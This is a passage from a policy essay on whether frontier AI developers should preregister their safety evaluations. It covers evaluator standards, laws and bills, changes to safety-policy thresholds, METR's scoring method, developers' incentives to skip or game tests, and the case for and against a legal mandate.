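Independent evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which helped write it, says it complies by controlling its own methods and analysis, refusing funding that depends on the results, and disclosing which evaluations it ran. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information but can't use redactions to hide unfavorable findings. SecureBio's list of practices doesn't include registering a plan, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still choose its headline result after seeing the scores, though it would have less reason to do so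 than the developer would.

Government institutes also test unreleased models under agreements with developers. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covered access to major models before and after release, as well as joint research on their risks. UK AISI preregisters only its own tests, so developers can still choose which of theirs to report.

None of these arrangements appears to require a registered plan for each of the developer's tests. The table shows what could enforce one.

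| Text | Status | What it asks for now | Possible lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Framework before release, full report by release | Fines and restrictions on sale |
| SB 53 | In force | Published framework, summaries of results | Civil penalties |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Civil penalties |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal use or release | Blocking release |
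| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent checks and approval before release | Refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent checks | Blocking release |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft guidance | Nothing binding | None |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Independence and disclosure by evaluators | Evaluators can turn down work |
| Institutes' agreements | Voluntary | Access for the institutes' own tests | Institutes can decline to vouch for a model |

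### If-then commitments and changing tests

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if its model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 58%. The developer then finds faults in the test and writes a harder one, on which the model solves 42%. The developer no longer has to add the safeguards, even though its promise hasn't changed.

METR warned in 2024 that updating evaluations in response to a crossed threshold "may undermine the public accountability that clear pre-commitments are meant to create". But it also expected better tests to replace its early ones, so it didn't want to freeze them.

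A good scoring method can make some changes harmless. METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human, from a few minutes to over a month of working time. It adds the model's success rates at all seven levels to get a total, L, and converts L into a time horizon of 4ᴸ / 60 hours. In one of METR's examples, success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% give an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

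Suppose each level has ten tasks. The model would solve an average of 33.4 of the 70 tasks, or 48%. If the developer added 30 tasks at the hardest level and the model failed them all, its success rate would drop to 33%. Its horizon would still be 1.7 hours, because each level counts equally however many tasks it contains. A developer could still pick unusually hard tasks within a level, since METR admits that human working time is an imperfect measure of what models find difficult.

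Developers largely control such changes under their own safety policies. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help would trigger stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company changed that trigger to a checkpoint that leads to more testing. In May 2025, eight days before it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, in the third version of the policy, it dropped its original commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready.

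OpenAI made similar changes in April 2025. It dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some of these changes may have been sensible, and both companies published their revised policies. But outsiders usually can't tell which results a company already had when it changed its policy. The timing of the insider exemption looks suspicious, but the company may only then have worked out what its security could achieve.

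A registry could treat a new test or threshold like any other late change to a plan. The developer would disclose which results it had already seen and report the model's scores on both the old and new tests. The old result would stand until an independent reviewer accepted the new test.

### How developers might respond to a registry

If a company registers 12 tests and reports nine, anyone can ask what happened to the other three. The company may respond by registering fewer tests.

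A hypothetical developer is considering an optional test that costs $1 million. A good result would bring in $10 million from reassured customers, while a bad one, if published, would cost $30 million in delays and safeguards. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance of a bad result. Without a registry, it can hide a bad result, so it gains an average of $6 million by testing (0.7 × 10 − 1). If it has to publish whatever it finds, it instead loses an average of $3 million (6 − 0.3 × 30), so it will probably skip the test.

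With these figures, the developer would test only models with less than a 22.5% chance of a bad result. A voluntary registry would therefore tend to attract tests of the models that least needed them. Making the test compulsory would help only if skipping it cost more than $3 million, but California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Threatening to block the model's release would be a much stronger deterrent.

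The example leaves out the developer's own interest in finding out whether its model is dangerous. This interest could be a good reason to test, but the developer might test privately and register nothing.

A developer has other ways around a registry, and the rules that stop them have costs too.

| Developer's response | Rule against it | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the test | A required minimum set of tests | The regulator may choose bad ones |
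| Tests after release | Results due before internal use or sale | Later launches |
| Tests an early, weaker checkpoint | A new test after a set amount of further training | Repeated testing, sometimes for trivial changes |
| Registers a vague plan | Required fields, with staff who reject incomplete entries | Staff time, and less freedom to adapt |
| Registers 50 tests and emphasizes the best | One primary outcome per risk, and a rule for combining results | Useful secondary evidence may get less attention |
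| Stops a test that is going badly | A publication date, and a reason for stopping | Some misleading partial results |
| Calls a failed test "practice" | A published count of practice runs | More record keeping |

A registry needs required fields because it can otherwise fill up with useless entries, as ClinicalTrials.gov did in 2005 when companies left many primary outcomes blank. But developers shouldn't have to register every experiment an engineer tries out of curiosity. The EU code requires open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities, and nobody can fully plan such tests in advance. A registry could exempt them as long as the developer used the results only to raise its estimate of the risk.

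The most expensive rule is probably the minimum set of tests. METR designed its protocol so that a small team could run it in about a month for a few million dollars. The EU code names four risks that every developer must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If testing for each risk cost $3 million, the total would be $12 million per model. That is 2.4% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to meet California's revenue threshold, and a company that released several models a year would pay it for each one. However, signatories to the EU code already have to evaluate these risks, and writing the plan down first would add little to their costs.

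### The case against a mandate

One objection is that the science isn't ready. NIST left detailed recommendations on testing methods out of a proposed standard because the methods are changing so quickly. Open Philanthropy thinks that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them, and that even current results are hard to interpret. A law that required today's tests could force developers to keep running them after they became useless.

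Registration doesn't have to prescribe a method, though. Trial registries accept almost any comparator, and an AI registry could let developers choose their tests as long as they registered their choices before running them. This answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to decide which tests developers can't skip. The regulator could name the risks and leave the developer to propose and defend a test for each, much as the EU code does. Some of those tests will be weak, but critics would at least have a chance to object before the results came in.

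Developers would also object to the delay before a launch, but a standing plan would reduce it. A developer would register its tasks, scoring and threshold once, then add a short entry for each new model giving the checkpoint and test dates. It would need a new plan only for a new kind of test.

Sealed registration addresses most of the concern about publishing dangerous details, but thieves could target a regulator's archive of attack methods. Developers could keep the hazardous files and deposit only their cryptographic hashes. This objection also has less force in Europe, where signatories to the code already promise to give the AI Office model reports with no redactions except those that national security laws require.

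The burden on small developers depends on whom the rule covers. The EU chapter's chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but they warn that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations could soon cover hundreds of models. California's revenue threshold exempts small companies, which is fair unless one of them builds a dangerous model. A threshold based on capability would be better targeted, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether testing was required. The EU code sensibly avoids this problem by letting a developer skip much of the full assessment if a new model scores no higher than an already accepted one on inexpensive benchmarks and nothing else suggests greater risk.

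Experience in medicine best supports a different objection, that registering AI evaluations would become mere paperwork. Journals and the FDA have done little to enforce trial registration, and AI developers could likewise file plans that nobody checks.

The best reply is to tie the check to something the developer needs, just as British ethics committees make registration a condition of approval. A regulator with the power to block a release could refuse to decide until someone had compared the results with the plan.

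Independent auditors could make that comparison. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes four audit levels proposed by AVERI, an organization founded by former OpenAI employees. Second-level audits should reveal cherry-picked results and differences between a company's policies and its behavior. AVERI wants frontier developers to undergo these audits within a year. An auditor would find cherry-picking much more easily with a dated plan than by reconstructing the company's intentions from internal messages.

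### Voluntary, contractual and statutory versions

Developers could start registering tests now, without waiting for a law, and learn which registration fields are useful and how often plans have to change. But companies that expected bad results could stay out, as in the invented example. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", and under a voluntary system each developer would decide when an assessment is appropriate.

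In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that companies decide how far voluntary commitments reach. That criticism also applies to a voluntary registry. The EU code is voluntary too, but it is stronger because a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

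A contract could bind a developer more firmly. MLCommons (2026), which makes AI benchmarks, plans to sell practice tests and official tests. Developers can use the practice tests to improve a model, and the official tests produce verified results that can support a risk label. Because MLCommons would run both, it could publish how many official attempts a company had made. Government buyers, insurers and evaluators could also refuse to rely on a result that has no registered plan.

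If a contract requires registration, a developer can find a less demanding partner, much as researchers can take an unregistered trial to a less careful journal. Evaluators could prevent this by adding registration to a shared standard such as AEF-1. They may have unusual bargaining power now. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could make a registered plan a condition of taking the job, although auditors competing for a few rich clients may not want to.

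A statute could cover every large developer and punish those that refused, but it would take longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and developers might release several generations of models before then. Legislators could require registration in general terms and let the regulator set the fields and minimum tests, so that the law itself does not contain tests that become outdated. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so California or New York could add a registration duty without waiting for Congress.
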